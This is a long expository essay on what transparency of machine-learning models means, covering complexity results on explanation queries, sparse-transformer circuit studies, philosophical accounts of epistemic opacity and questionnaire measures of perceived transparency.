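These gaps between models all depend on unproved assumptions. Most need only P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. The gap between decision diagrams and networks on sufficient reasons also requires Σ₂ᵖ to be strictly harder than NP. If P equals NP, all the differences on the first two queries disappear. P versus NP is still open, and *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

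In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The hypothesis held that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables, for some constant c above zero. The refutation doesn't affect the table, because the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial. It doesn't make explanations quicker to compute in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes anything that fits in a computer's memory.

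The refutation has more bearing on another theorem by Barceló and colleagues, about depth. The table shows no difference between shallow and deep networks, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterized complexity, which studies how running time grows when one number in the problem, here the number of allowed changes, stays small. They show that, for networks whose weights have few digits, minimum change is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36. They assume that each level of the W(Maj) hierarchy, a series of problem classes, contains problems that the level below lacks.

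Theorems of this kind need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, as Dániel Marx's lecture slides, *Lower bounds for parameterized problems*, explain. The slides list the Exponential Time Hypothesis as one option. The hypothesis implied, for instance, that the time needed to find k people in a network who all know each other must grow very steeply with k. Researchers now have to assume such claims directly. Barceló and colleagues already did, so their theorem stands as they stated it, but the field has lost one of its main reasons for believing assumptions like theirs.

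#### What the complexity classes leave out

These results concern the worst cases of whole types of model, so they don't capture Lipton's point that a small network may be easier to follow than a huge tree. The minimum change problem is classed as easy for a perceptron with a million inputs, which no person could work through, and as hard for a network with three inputs, even though a person could check all eight cases by hand. Barceló and colleagues tested whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with what engineers already believed about trees, linear models and networks, and it mostly does. They don't claim to have found the right definition.

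### Circuit size in sparse networks

Other researchers have tried to give neural networks a simpler structure and then measure the improvement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

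The team then gave each model 20 simple Python programming tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as many of the model's internal units as they could while keeping its performance at a set level, replacing each removed unit's activity with its average activity. The part of the model that remained is called a circuit, and its size is the number of connections. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about as well.

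The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one. Later in the network, a component that moves information along the text uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

A circuit that counts brackets provided a better test of understanding. Gao and colleagues worked out that the model determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and they chose ones that looked simple. They call circuit size "only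 a proxy for interpretability".

The value of circuit size as a proxy for transparency depends on whether the circuit does what the model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but also found circuits that misrepresent the model. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a nonsense task the model had not learned. The search still found a circuit with about 30 units and over 95% accuracy. A circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units.

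Another of Drori's tasks was to match a pronoun to the first of two names. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits extracted from it were almost always wrong. These circuits apparently chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, which worked on all the examples used to find them. Drori removed units by setting them to zero, which gives smaller circuits than replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori suspects that averaging would have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 units for a task this simple.

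A small circuit may also be only one of several routes to the same output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons on 16 prompts. In 14 cases, the circuit alone reproduced at least 95% of the model's confidence in the right word. Removing the circuit cut that confidence to a fifth or less in 11 cases, but in the other five, more than a fifth remained.

The result can also depend on what is counted. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image classifiers that others had already trained. The circuits behind each decision then contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes, which are the units a reader has to interpret: circuits used 15% of the nodes on average in the original model and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned models. Counting only weights would therefore have suggested a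 large gain in transparency. Zhang's result and that of Gao and colleagues can both be right, because Zhang removed weights after training, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their models with few weights from the start. For language models, the choice between counting neurons and counting features extracted by a second network may matter less than researchers expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of such features.

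Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights instead of circuits and come close to measuring decomposability. They switch off a weight, record where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they test the rule on new text. The weight passes if restoring it only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half of the text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

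These figures support the claim that structure matters, since the same test gave very different results on differently built models. They also show that even the sparse models are far from the bank's formula, in which every weight has a short description. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable systems.

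### Whether these measures describe the model or its readers

Lipton's definition of simulatability refers to a "reasonable" time, which depends on who is doing the arithmetic. Most of the other measures also involve people. Slack and colleagues checked their operation count against the performance of online volunteers. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) instead starts from a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable changed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ask for short descriptions because people can read them. A critic can say that all these researchers are measuring how well certain people cope with a model and calling the result a property of the model.

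A defender can reply that people often use measures calibrated on humans to describe things. Engineers used experiments on listeners to make sound-level meters give more weight to the pitches people hear best, but a meter still measures the sound and gives the same reading whether or not anyone is listening. Likewise, once Slack and colleagues have fixed their counting rule, a computer can apply it to a model nobody has seen. On this reply, human limits explain why people care about operation counts, but the count itself is a property of the model and its input.

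The reply works only if readers are alike enough for one calibration to serve them all, so it needs something like a typical human as a reference. Lipton argues that because human cognition has a limited capacity, the ambiguity in "reasonable" can only span several orders of magnitude. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) accepts that the required simplicity depends on the user, but holds that the ambiguity would certainly disappear beyond a few orders of magnitude. Scoring a loan applicant takes six operations, and producing one token with R1 takes at least six billion times as many, a gap so large that no difference in readers' training or talent could reverse the order of those models.

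That settles the extreme cases, but many of the models people argue about lie in between, in a range that spans several orders of magnitude. A tree with 40 questions may be simple for a statistician and too hard for an applicant to follow. Slack and colleagues' results fall in this range, and the operation count predicted participants' accuracy for only one of the three types of model they tested. The count would need recalibrating before anyone relied on it as a measure of transparency. Barceló and colleagues avoid this problem by using a measure that doesn't depend on people, but it classes a perceptron with a million inputs as easy to interpret.

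Decomposability is harder to defend as a purely structural property. If the bank renames its three inputs A, B and C, the formula still has the same number of weights, takes the same six operations and falls in the same complexity class. A reader can still compute every score, but she can no longer tell that the −3 is a penalty for missed payments. Lipton counts anonymous inputs as a failure of decomposability, so on his definition the model has become less transparent although its mathematics is unchanged. The names are more naturally seen as part of the model's documentation, though a defender of the structural view could insist that they are part of the model itself. If they are documentation, decomposability depends partly on disclosure, and only simulatability and the various counts remain structural.

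## The view that transparency is a relation between a system and a person

On the relational view, a model is transparent or opaque only in relation to a particular person. The bank's formula is transparent to the statistician, who can work out any applicant's score, but opaque to an applicant who can't read formulas. People call transparency human-centric mainly because they think a claim about how transparent a model is must be partly a claim about the person trying to understand it.

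### Opaque to whom, and when

Most philosophers who discuss this view start from a definition of opacity, the opposite of transparency. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque "relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" if X does not know all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, such as climate models, but others have since applied his definition to machine learning.

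The definition refers to a time, so the bank's formula can stop being opaque to the applicant once a friend teaches her to read it. If transparency is simply the absence of opacity, the formula then becomes transparent to her.

Humphreys calls a process "essentially" opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. The applicant needed only a lesson to understand the formula, so it was never essentially opaque to her. But working through R1's computation for one token by hand would take more than a thousand years, so if every multiplication is relevant, R1 is essentially opaque to every human. This impossibility is practical rather than logical. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that it depends on how much time, money and computing power the agent has.

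Humphreys says much less about which elements are relevant. In his example of a mathematical proof, one reader may treat a step as part of the justification and another may find it too trivial to include. He also notes that his definition is all-or-nothing, and he leaves it to readers to construct partial versions. Taken literally, the definition makes a model as opaque to someone who lacks one relevant fact as to someone who knows none.

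### The argument for relativity

The argument for the relational view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system is transparent only if someone can know its relevant elements.
2. Which elements are relevant depends on the person's purpose.
3. What a person can know depends on their abilities.
4. So a system's transparency has no value until someone names the person and the purpose.

"No value" here means what it means in algebra, where x + 3 has no value until someone supplies x.

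People who think transparency is disclosure reject the first premise, since they count a published formula as transparent even if nobody can read it. People who think transparency is structural can accept all three premises and resist the conclusion, because "someone" is ambiguous. If it means "at least one human being", we can call a system transparent without saying to whom. On that reading, the bank's formula is transparent because statisticians can follow it, and R1 is not transparent, because nobody could follow it.

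The conclusion therefore follows only if "someone" means a particular person. That is often the natural reading, since a stranger's ability to follow the formula does little to help an applicant understand it. But the argument then depends heavily on whether purposes and abilities change how transparent a system is.

### What different people need to know

Zednik makes the best-known case that purposes matter. He argues that a computing system can be opaque only to some agent, not in itself. His example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant. He takes the roles below from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues.

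| Role | Example | What this person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bank teller | That dates of birth go in with the year first |
| Executor | Back-office employee | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision |
| Data-subject | Past customer | Which of their personal data the training set contains |
| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the system links a foreign birthplace with high risk |
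| Creator | Software engineer | Which internal variables lead from the inputs to the output |

Only the engineer in this table has to look inside the system. The teller wants to know what the system does, and Zednik thinks most of the others want to know why, meaning which features of the world its behaviour tracks. He illustrates the difference with a probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. An officer who knew every input and output would know what the network did, but not that it was responding to the weather. Zednik concludes that making a system transparent can involve "looking out" at its environment instead of looking in.

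On this view, if a teller needs to know only how to enter a date and read off a number, a network with billions of weights becomes transparent to her as soon as she has read a one-page manual. Most people would say that she can use the network but that it is still a black box. Zednik can reply that it is transparent to her only as an operator, and that she would need to know more if she had to defend one of its decisions. But a bank could exploit this broad sense of the word by calling its model transparent to staff when it had only taught them to enter data and read the result.

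### Three things to know about a program

Creel (2019), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives a more precise account of what there is to know. She distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the program's code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

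The bank's posted formula provides functional transparency. It doesn't show structural details, such as whether the bank's code rounds incomes down to the nearest 10,000 before multiplying. It also doesn't show what happened to a particular applicant. Suppose she earns 30,000, has missed no payments and has spent one year in her job, so she should score 7. If a clerk types 3,000 for her income, she scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and the bank refuses her. The formula and the code are both correct, and only a record of that run would reveal the mistake.

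Creel argues that a system can have any one of these forms without the others, and draws most of her examples from science. Climate models fill up with kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory, so a model may run a somewhat different algorithm from the tidy one on paper. Widely used software can have unnoticed structural problems. When cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation with two standard packages, they found coding errors that their field had not known about. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics, and neither the algorithm nor the code would show it.

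A tool that helps with one task may be useless for another. LIME, for example, can give a doctor the three or four symptoms that counted most towards a diagnosis of flu. The diagnostic system never uses this list, so it is little help to an engineer trying to find which part of the system is broken. A full trace of the system's calculations might help the engineer, but the doctor could not use it.

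Creel sets aside secrecy and lay users' lack of skill, and considers only people who are "skilled and knowledgeable". Her examples are therefore useful for testing the second premise by itself, because they show that equally able experts can need different kinds of transparency.

Even so, her examples may not show that transparency depends on anyone's purpose. A lorry driver approaching a low bridge cares about the lorry's height, and one approaching a weak bridge cares about its weight, but neither property depends on the driver. A defender of the structural view could likewise say that a program has three separate properties, and that a person's task only determines which one they ask about. This seems right to the extent that people can state which aspect they care about, and how precisely they need to know it, without mentioning their purpose. The second premise then shows that "transparent"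 is incomplete until someone names an aspect, and whether they must also name a person depends on the third premise.

### Computation and representation

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif separates two questions that debates about opacity tend to conflate. The first is whether opacity is a property of an AI system or describes the situation of the people trying to understand it. The second is whether those people fail to understand the computation or what the model represents. For the second distinction, Greif uses terms from the philosopher Florian Boge. A model is h-opaque to an observer who can't see how it operates, and w-opaque to one who can't see what it represents.

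The bank's formula with its inputs renamed A, B and C is w-opaque but not h-opaque. The reverse is also possible, since people can understand a model's predictions even when nobody can follow its workings.

Greif thinks that representation is a special problem for computer models, because the same few basic operations can model almost anything. A single brushstroke in a painting may depict a branch, but the operations in a computer model are more like letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing individually. A person could check every operation without learning what the model is about. Explanation methods that make a network's calculations simpler to follow may therefore not reduce its w-opacity. Greif expects w-opacity to be especially hard to overcome in deep neural networks, because they work out their own features from data instead of starting from an analogy chosen by a scientist.

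### Abilities and background knowledge

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make much of the case for the third premise. They hold that opacity "is not a definitive property" and depends largely on the audience, the purpose and the field of application, though they accept that people often call AI systems opaque without qualification. In their account, a person comes to understand a model by using what they already know to reason about transparent insights into it.

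Their main example is a decision tree. Someone who knows how to follow the branches and what the features mean can understand a small tree from a drawing of it. As the tree grows, more readers find it too large to reason about. Software can then do part of the reasoning for them. For instance, it might search the tree for a case very similar to the reader's own that ended in the opposite decision, and show her what differed. She can then understand her own result even though the tree is as large as before.

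But the title of their paper is about explainability, and they treat transparency differently. They list it among the properties of a system, and say that an object falling from a table is "a transparent phenomenon per se", regardless of how much physics the observer knows. On this usage, the bank's formula could be equally transparent to everyone, and only their understanding of it would vary. This fits the structural view quite well. Yet Sokol and Flach also call linear models transparent "given a reasonable number of features", and what is reasonable depends on the reader. Similarly, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* counts a model as transparent if "by itself it is understandable", but describes understandability as "a two-sided matter" involving both the model and the human.

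Greif distinguishes differences in ability between individuals from differences between whole populations. Two applicants may differ because one studied statistics. All humans share limits on how much information they can take in, which other agents, such as AI systems, might not have. Greif places Humphreys at the broad end of this scale, since his definition allows for agents of any kind, and Zednik at the specific end. But even Zednik distinguishes people only by role. He acknowledges in a footnote that two people in the same role may need different explanations, and leaves those differences out of his account.

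### Filling in the slots

Software engineers have turned the relational idea into a definition with blanks to fill in. An early version, *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), made explainability relative to a target group and to the thing that needs explaining. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, define a system S as explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A in a context C, if and only if some explainer E can give A information I that enables A to understand X in C. The definition concerns explainability, but it also works as a template for claims about relational transparency. For two of the bank's readers, the blanks might look like this:

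| Slot | Loan applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| System | The bank's loan model | The bank's loan model |
| Aspect | Why it refused her | Whether it turns away parents returning to work more often than others |
| Addressee | Someone who can't read formulas | Someone trained in statistics |
| Context | At home with a letter, and nobody to ask | Three weeks at the bank |
| Explainer | The loan officer who writes the letter | The bank's data team |
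| Information | Her missed payment cost three points, and she was one point short | The formula, past applicants' records and proof that the bank uses this formula |

If a bank sends applicants clear letters but refuses to open its records to the auditor, its model is explainable to the applicant but not to the auditor, each with respect to the aspect in the table. Records that are enough for an auditor with three weeks might not be enough for one with an hour, because the context is different.

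The context also has to limit the time and effort an explanation can take. Without such a limit, almost any simple model would be explainable to almost anyone, because a devoted tutor could eventually teach most applicants enough statistics to audit the bank themselves. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* deals with part of this problem by requiring a definite means of producing the explanation, such as a program or a human expert, rather than just the theoretical existence of an explanation.

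*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adds the explanation's goal to the relation. If the applicant wants to apply again after the bank's refusal, she needs to know that one more year in her job would be enough, but if she wants to challenge the refusal, she needs the figures the bank entered for her. The paper also distinguishes the system that gives the explanation from the system being explained, and calls a system self-explainable when the two are the same.

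### Relational is not the same as subjective

Transparency can depend on the person without being a matter of opinion. Peanuts, for example, are dangerous to some people and harmless to others, and a person can be wrong about which group she belongs to. Similarly, someone can read every word of a contract and be sure she understands it, but wrongly believe that she can cancel at any time.

The same is true of the bank's formula. If an applicant says she understands it perfectly, someone can ask her what she would score with one more missed payment, and her answer will be right or wrong whatever she believes. Sokol and Flach recommend this kind of questioning and compare it to the way schools examine pupils. They also cite work by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training saw drawings of whole decision trees and still wrongly took the feature at the top to be the most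 important one.

The second premise also threatens to make opacity subjective, in a subtler way. Beisbart (2021) objects in *Opacity thought through* that if each agent's own projects determine which elements are relevant, opacity becomes "a matter of arbitrary interests". An applicant who doesn't care why the bank refused her has no project that requires her to know anything about the model. So there are no relevant elements she fails to know, and the model isn't opaque to her. This implies that a bank could make its model more transparent by making applicants lose interest in it.

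The relational view can avoid this result by taking purposes from roles or rights rather than individual curiosity. On Zednik's account, an applicant's position gives her a need to know which factors led to the decision, and she remains ignorant of them whether or not she minds. This makes relevance more public, but somebody still has to decide what people in each role need to know. People who disagree about what applicants are entitled to know will disagree about how transparent a loan model is to applicants.

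### Beisbart's average scientist

Beisbart prefers to define opacity relative to humans in general. He calls the application of a method opaque to the extent that it is difficult for average scientists "to know and to understand why the outcome has arisen". He imagines scientists who have set up the method, know in outline how it works and have just applied it for the first time. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are.

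The word "understand" is important here because Beisbart thinks Humphreys was wrong to define opacity by knowledge alone. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable exceeded 1 at a certain step, and she knows all the values at the step before, but she may not see which of those values was responsible or be able to say what would have happened if one of them had been different.

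Beisbart applies this to a British climate model that projected a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can explain the figure in a general way by citing the starting conditions, the model's equations and the evidence that the program solves them properly. But they can't easily say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently. They could find out by running the simulation again, but this takes a lot of computing time, which Beisbart counts as part of the difficulty.

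His definition describes something very close to a property of the model. Anyone can apply it without naming a user, and it allows for degrees, so it can rank methods. An average scientist can see immediately that the refused applicant would have scored 7 without her missed payment, but nobody could predict by hand how changing one of R1's weights would affect its next word. The formula is therefore less opaque than R1, whoever the particular reader is.

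Beisbart's account still depends on a person and a purpose, but it specifies both. The person is an average scientist, and the purpose is to understand why an outcome arose. This is sensible for simulations, whose users are mostly scientists. He adds that the average scientist's exact ability doesn't matter, because simulations are opaque regardless. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, go further and define "fundamental" opacity by generalising over agents.

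The choice of person matters much more for loan models. Beisbart notes that whatever scientists find difficult will also be difficult for laypeople, so a model that is opaque by his standard is opaque to nearly everyone. The bank's formula, however, is transparent by his standard but opaque to an applicant who can't read it. His definition can therefore show that R1 is opaque to nearly everyone, but not that applicants will be able to follow the formula.

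It is also unclear whether the standard should change as scientists do. If "average scientists" means whoever is working at the time, better training could make every existing model more transparent without any change to the models. Fixing the standard to the scientists of 2021 would prevent this, but would make the measure less useful as their successors learned more. This choice would not arise if transparency were a structural property of the model.

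### When the fault lies with the system

Some philosophers object that the relational view blames people for problems in the systems. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from agents' limitations. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* blames opacity on the developers of simulations, who fail to follow good engineering practice and leave programs that are hard to maintain. If that is correct, much of the opacity that Humphreys considered essential is avoidable.

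Both are claims about what causes opacity, and a relation between a system and a person can be caused by either one. A letter may be illegible to someone because she has lost her glasses or because the writer had terrible handwriting. In the second case the writer is at fault, but the letter is still illegible *to* its readers. The relational view is therefore compatible with the charge that developers write bad code. Alvarado's point has more force if no change in the agents would ever reduce the opacity. Mentioning a person would then add nothing, and it would be simpler to call the opacity a property of the system.

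### Comparing two models

If a model's transparency is undefined until someone names a person and a purpose, it might seem that nobody can call one model more transparent than another. Buyers and regulators need to make such comparisons, as do engineers who want to know whether they have improved a model.

Even if transparency is relative to a person, one system can still be more transparent than another overall. Suppose the bank considers replacing its formula with a network of billions of weights. The teller, who only enters data, would notice no difference, but the applicant, the auditor and the statistician would all find the network harder to understand. The formula is more transparent overall because it is at least as transparent to everyone and more transparent to some.

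Now suppose the alternative is a flowchart of ten yes-or-no questions. An applicant who can't read formulas can use the flowchart to trace how she was refused. The statistician prefers the formula because she can see at once how much a missed payment counts against any applicant, whereas in the flowchart the effect may depend on the other answers. Neither model is more transparent to everyone. Similarly, an English novel is easier than a French one for some readers and harder for others, though both are easier than a page of cipher.

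The relational view therefore gives a partial ranking, with gaps where readers really do differ in which model they understand better. One option is to report a separate result for each audience, as the IEEE's transparency standard does. A bank that wants a single ranking of the formula and the flowchart has to decide how much weight to give an applicant's understanding relative to a statistician's, which it can't determine by inspecting the two models more closely.

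## The view that transparency is what users perceive

On the perception view, the bank's model is as transparent as people find it. If applicants feel the bank has been open about how it judged them, the model is transparent, and the way to find out is to ask them.

### Why perception might be what matters

An applicant whom the bank has just refused has to decide whether to appeal, apply again or try another bank. She can act only on what she noticed and how she understood it. She may complain if she suspects the bank of hiding something, even though the formula is on a public page she has never visited. If she thinks she knows from the bank's letter why it refused her, she probably won't complain, even if she has misread the letter. To predict what she will do, the bank needs to know how open its model seems to her, which it can't learn by studying the model's weights.

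People often fail to notice what a company discloses. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) draws on interviews with people who work on a recommender system (software that picks what to show each person) and with people who use it to order from local businesses. The practitioners hoped that giving reasons for the recommendations would make the system more transparent, but many of the users had not noticed the reasons or did not find them effective. Giving reasons did not make the system more transparent to the users who missed them.

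*Information That Matters* (2024) cites evidence that people who distrust an institution also distrust its automated decisions and the accompanying explanations. Two banks could therefore send applicants the same letter explaining a decision and get very different reactions. A defender of the perception view would say that a measure of transparency that gives both banks the same score leaves out what matters to applicants.

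### Who defines transparency this way

The view is common in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology. Shin and Park argued in 2019 that nobody can measure transparency as a feature of algorithms, because it involves "subjective dimensions that can be experienced and perceived by users". *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) cites them and defines technology transparency as "users having their desired information about the technology". This definition makes any technology transparent to people who want no information about it, which is the same problem that Beisbart found in tying opacity to each person's interests.

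Researchers on recommender systems often take a similar approach. Hellmann, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2022), in *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Users' Perception of Transparency*, hold that transparency as a quality for users "can only be assessed by measuring users' perception and understanding". Researchers who study organisations also measure transparency with questionnaires. The *German Version of the Extended DCA-Transparency Scale* measures "an individual's perception of the quality of a sender's shared information". It scores disclosure, clarity, accuracy, timeliness and relevance separately, and even the disclosure score measures how much people feel they have been told.

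### Building a questionnaire

Researchers measure users' perceptions by asking how far they agree with statements, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Many use only one or two statements. Cramer, Stash and colleagues (2008), who tested three versions of an art recommender on 60 people, used "I understand why the system recommended the artworks it did" and one similar statement. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) warns that researchers often skip developing a proper scale, which leaves the quality of their measurements in doubt. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies and notes that the field still has no agreed framework for evaluating explanations.

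Hellmann and colleagues wanted a better measure than one or two statements. They drew up 92 statements based on the parts of a recommender system, questions that people commonly ask about AI, and six interviews in which users explained and sketched how recommender systems work. They cut these to 34 by rewording them and removing duplicates. They then asked 171 people to open a service they already used, such as Netflix or Amazon, choose something they would really watch or buy, and then rate the 34 statements from 1 to 5.

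Hellmann and colleagues used factor analysis to decide which statements to keep. This method looks for groups of statements that people tend to rate alike and treats each group as a sign of one underlying perception, called a factor. The team dropped statements that fit no group well or fit several, removing 13 in the first stage and eight in the second. This left 13 statements in four groups.

| Factor | Number of statements | Example | Cronbach's alpha |
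|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | "I understood what data was used by the system to infer my preferences." | 0.84 |
| Output | 3 | "I understood why the items were recommended to me." | 0.80 |
| Functionality | 5 | "The system provided information about how my preferences were inferred." | 0.85 |
| Interaction | 2 | "I know what needs to be changed in order to get better recommendations" | 0.89 |

Cronbach's alpha is a measure of reliability, which here means how consistently people answer the statements in a group. If *k* statements correlate with one another at *r* on average, and people's answers vary equally on all of them, then

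alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Two statements need a correlation of about 0.80 to reach an alpha of 0.89. The whole questionnaire has an alpha of 0.88, but its 13 statements need an average correlation of only 0.37 to reach that. A long questionnaire can therefore look very consistent even if its statements are only loosely related.

Validity is whether the statements measure what they are supposed to measure. Applicants might answer consistently about the bank's model while reacting mainly to the friendly tone of its letter. Nobody can observe a perception directly, so researchers check whether the scores relate to other measures as expected. For instance, Hellmann and colleagues checked whether their functionality score measured something other than how good people thought the explanations were. They treated the two as distinct because the scores shared 34% of their variation, while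 the functionality factor accounted for 53% of the variation in its own statements.

They ran both stages of the factor analysis on the same 171 people, so it is unclear whether a new sample would produce the same four groups. They also did not test whether people who said they understood the recommendations really did, and they warn that participants may have overrated themselves.

Wording can affect scores more than a high alpha would suggest. Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, studied a six-statement scale of how far people feel able to perceive, understand and predict what a system does with information. They gave it to 317 users of Germany's Covid contact-tracing app and 230 Spotify users, and its alpha was above 0.9 in both groups. Among the Spotify users, it also correlated at 0.62 with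 a measure from Hellmann and colleagues, which is encouraging if both are meant to capture perceived transparency.

The Spotify users also completed a plain-language version of the scale, which had an alpha of 0.89. The two versions correlated at only 0.52, so scores on one accounted for 27% of the variation in the other. The plain version has more statements that begin with "I", and Schrills and colleagues suspect that people's general view of themselves influenced their answers to it more. People who enjoy engaging with technology scored higher on the plain version, while the original scale showed no significant link of this kind among the Spotify users.

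### What moves people's ratings

These ratings partly reflect things that have little to do with access to a system's workings. Hellmann and colleagues found that people were more likely to say they understood why a service had recommended something if they thought the recommendation suited them. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived accuracy was associated with an increase of 0.45 standard deviations in the output score, while the quality of the explanations had no significant effect on that score. If loan applicants behave similarly, approved applicants will find the bank's model more transparent than refused applicants will, although the formula is the same for everyone.

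In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether text from a language model makes explanations easier to follow. They showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that explainable-AI methods produce, including a LIME chart about heart attacks and a heat map marking a suspected fault on a circuit board. Each person saw all seven charts without text and all seven with a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, in either order. Each time, they rated "I understand how the model works" and a statement about their trust in the prediction, both from 1 to 5.

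With the text, average perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points to 3.96, and average trust rose by 0.26 points to 4.01. Trust rose more among people whose perceived understanding rose more, by about 0.68 points per point of understanding. At that rate, a 0.35-point rise in understanding would correspond to a 0.24-point rise in trust, which is nearly the whole rise observed. But Truss and colleagues measured perceived understanding without manipulating it separately, so we can't conclude that it caused the trust. People who liked the text might have rated both higher for that reason.

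Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the models better. They acknowledge that logical-sounding text may have created an "illusion" of understanding, and they recommend adding comprehension checks in high-stakes settings. Their design makes this worry more serious because they instructed the language model to describe how each system helps users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. Readers of the circuit board text learned that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points. The accuracy figure is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

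*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 155 students in an introductory programming course. The students explained pieces of code in plain English, and a grader based on GPT-4 marked their answers and gave feedback. The 74 students in the control group knew only that the grader used AI. The other 81 first read that the grader judges the overall meaning of an answer, without looking for keywords, and is about as accurate as human graders. Beside each question, they also saw how many real student answers the researchers had tested the grader on and how accurate it had been.

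On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the accuracy of their grading at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.59 in the control group. They were no more willing to let the grader mark their exams (0.78 against 0.84). The groups differed significantly, at the usual 5% level, only on accuracy out of nine survey questions. If the information had no effect and the nine answers were independent, chance would produce at least one such difference about 37% of the time.

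Orgill and colleagues did not ask students how transparent the grader seemed, so their study is about the effect of disclosure on perceived accuracy. They quizzed the informed students on the statement, allowing several attempts, but did not quiz the control group. The tests before and after the activity measured how well students explained code. The trial therefore can't show whether the informed students understood the grader better than the control group did. They may have given higher ratings just because they believed what they had read about its accuracy, which would be reasonable.

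More information can also lower such ratings. *What Are You Hiding?* (2018) describes an experiment with a tool that scored how positive or negative people's writing was. Users judged the tool less accurate when it was more transparent, although the effect was smaller when the score differed from what they expected.

### Whether people can be wrong about transparency

The main conceptual objection to the view is that a perception must be of something. One statement on the scale by Hein and colleagues is "It seems transparent to me how the technological product works." If "transparent" meant "seems transparent", a person who agreed with this would be reporting that the product seems to seem transparent, and the word would remain undefined. She must mean something else, probably that she can tell how the product works, and she could be wrong about that.

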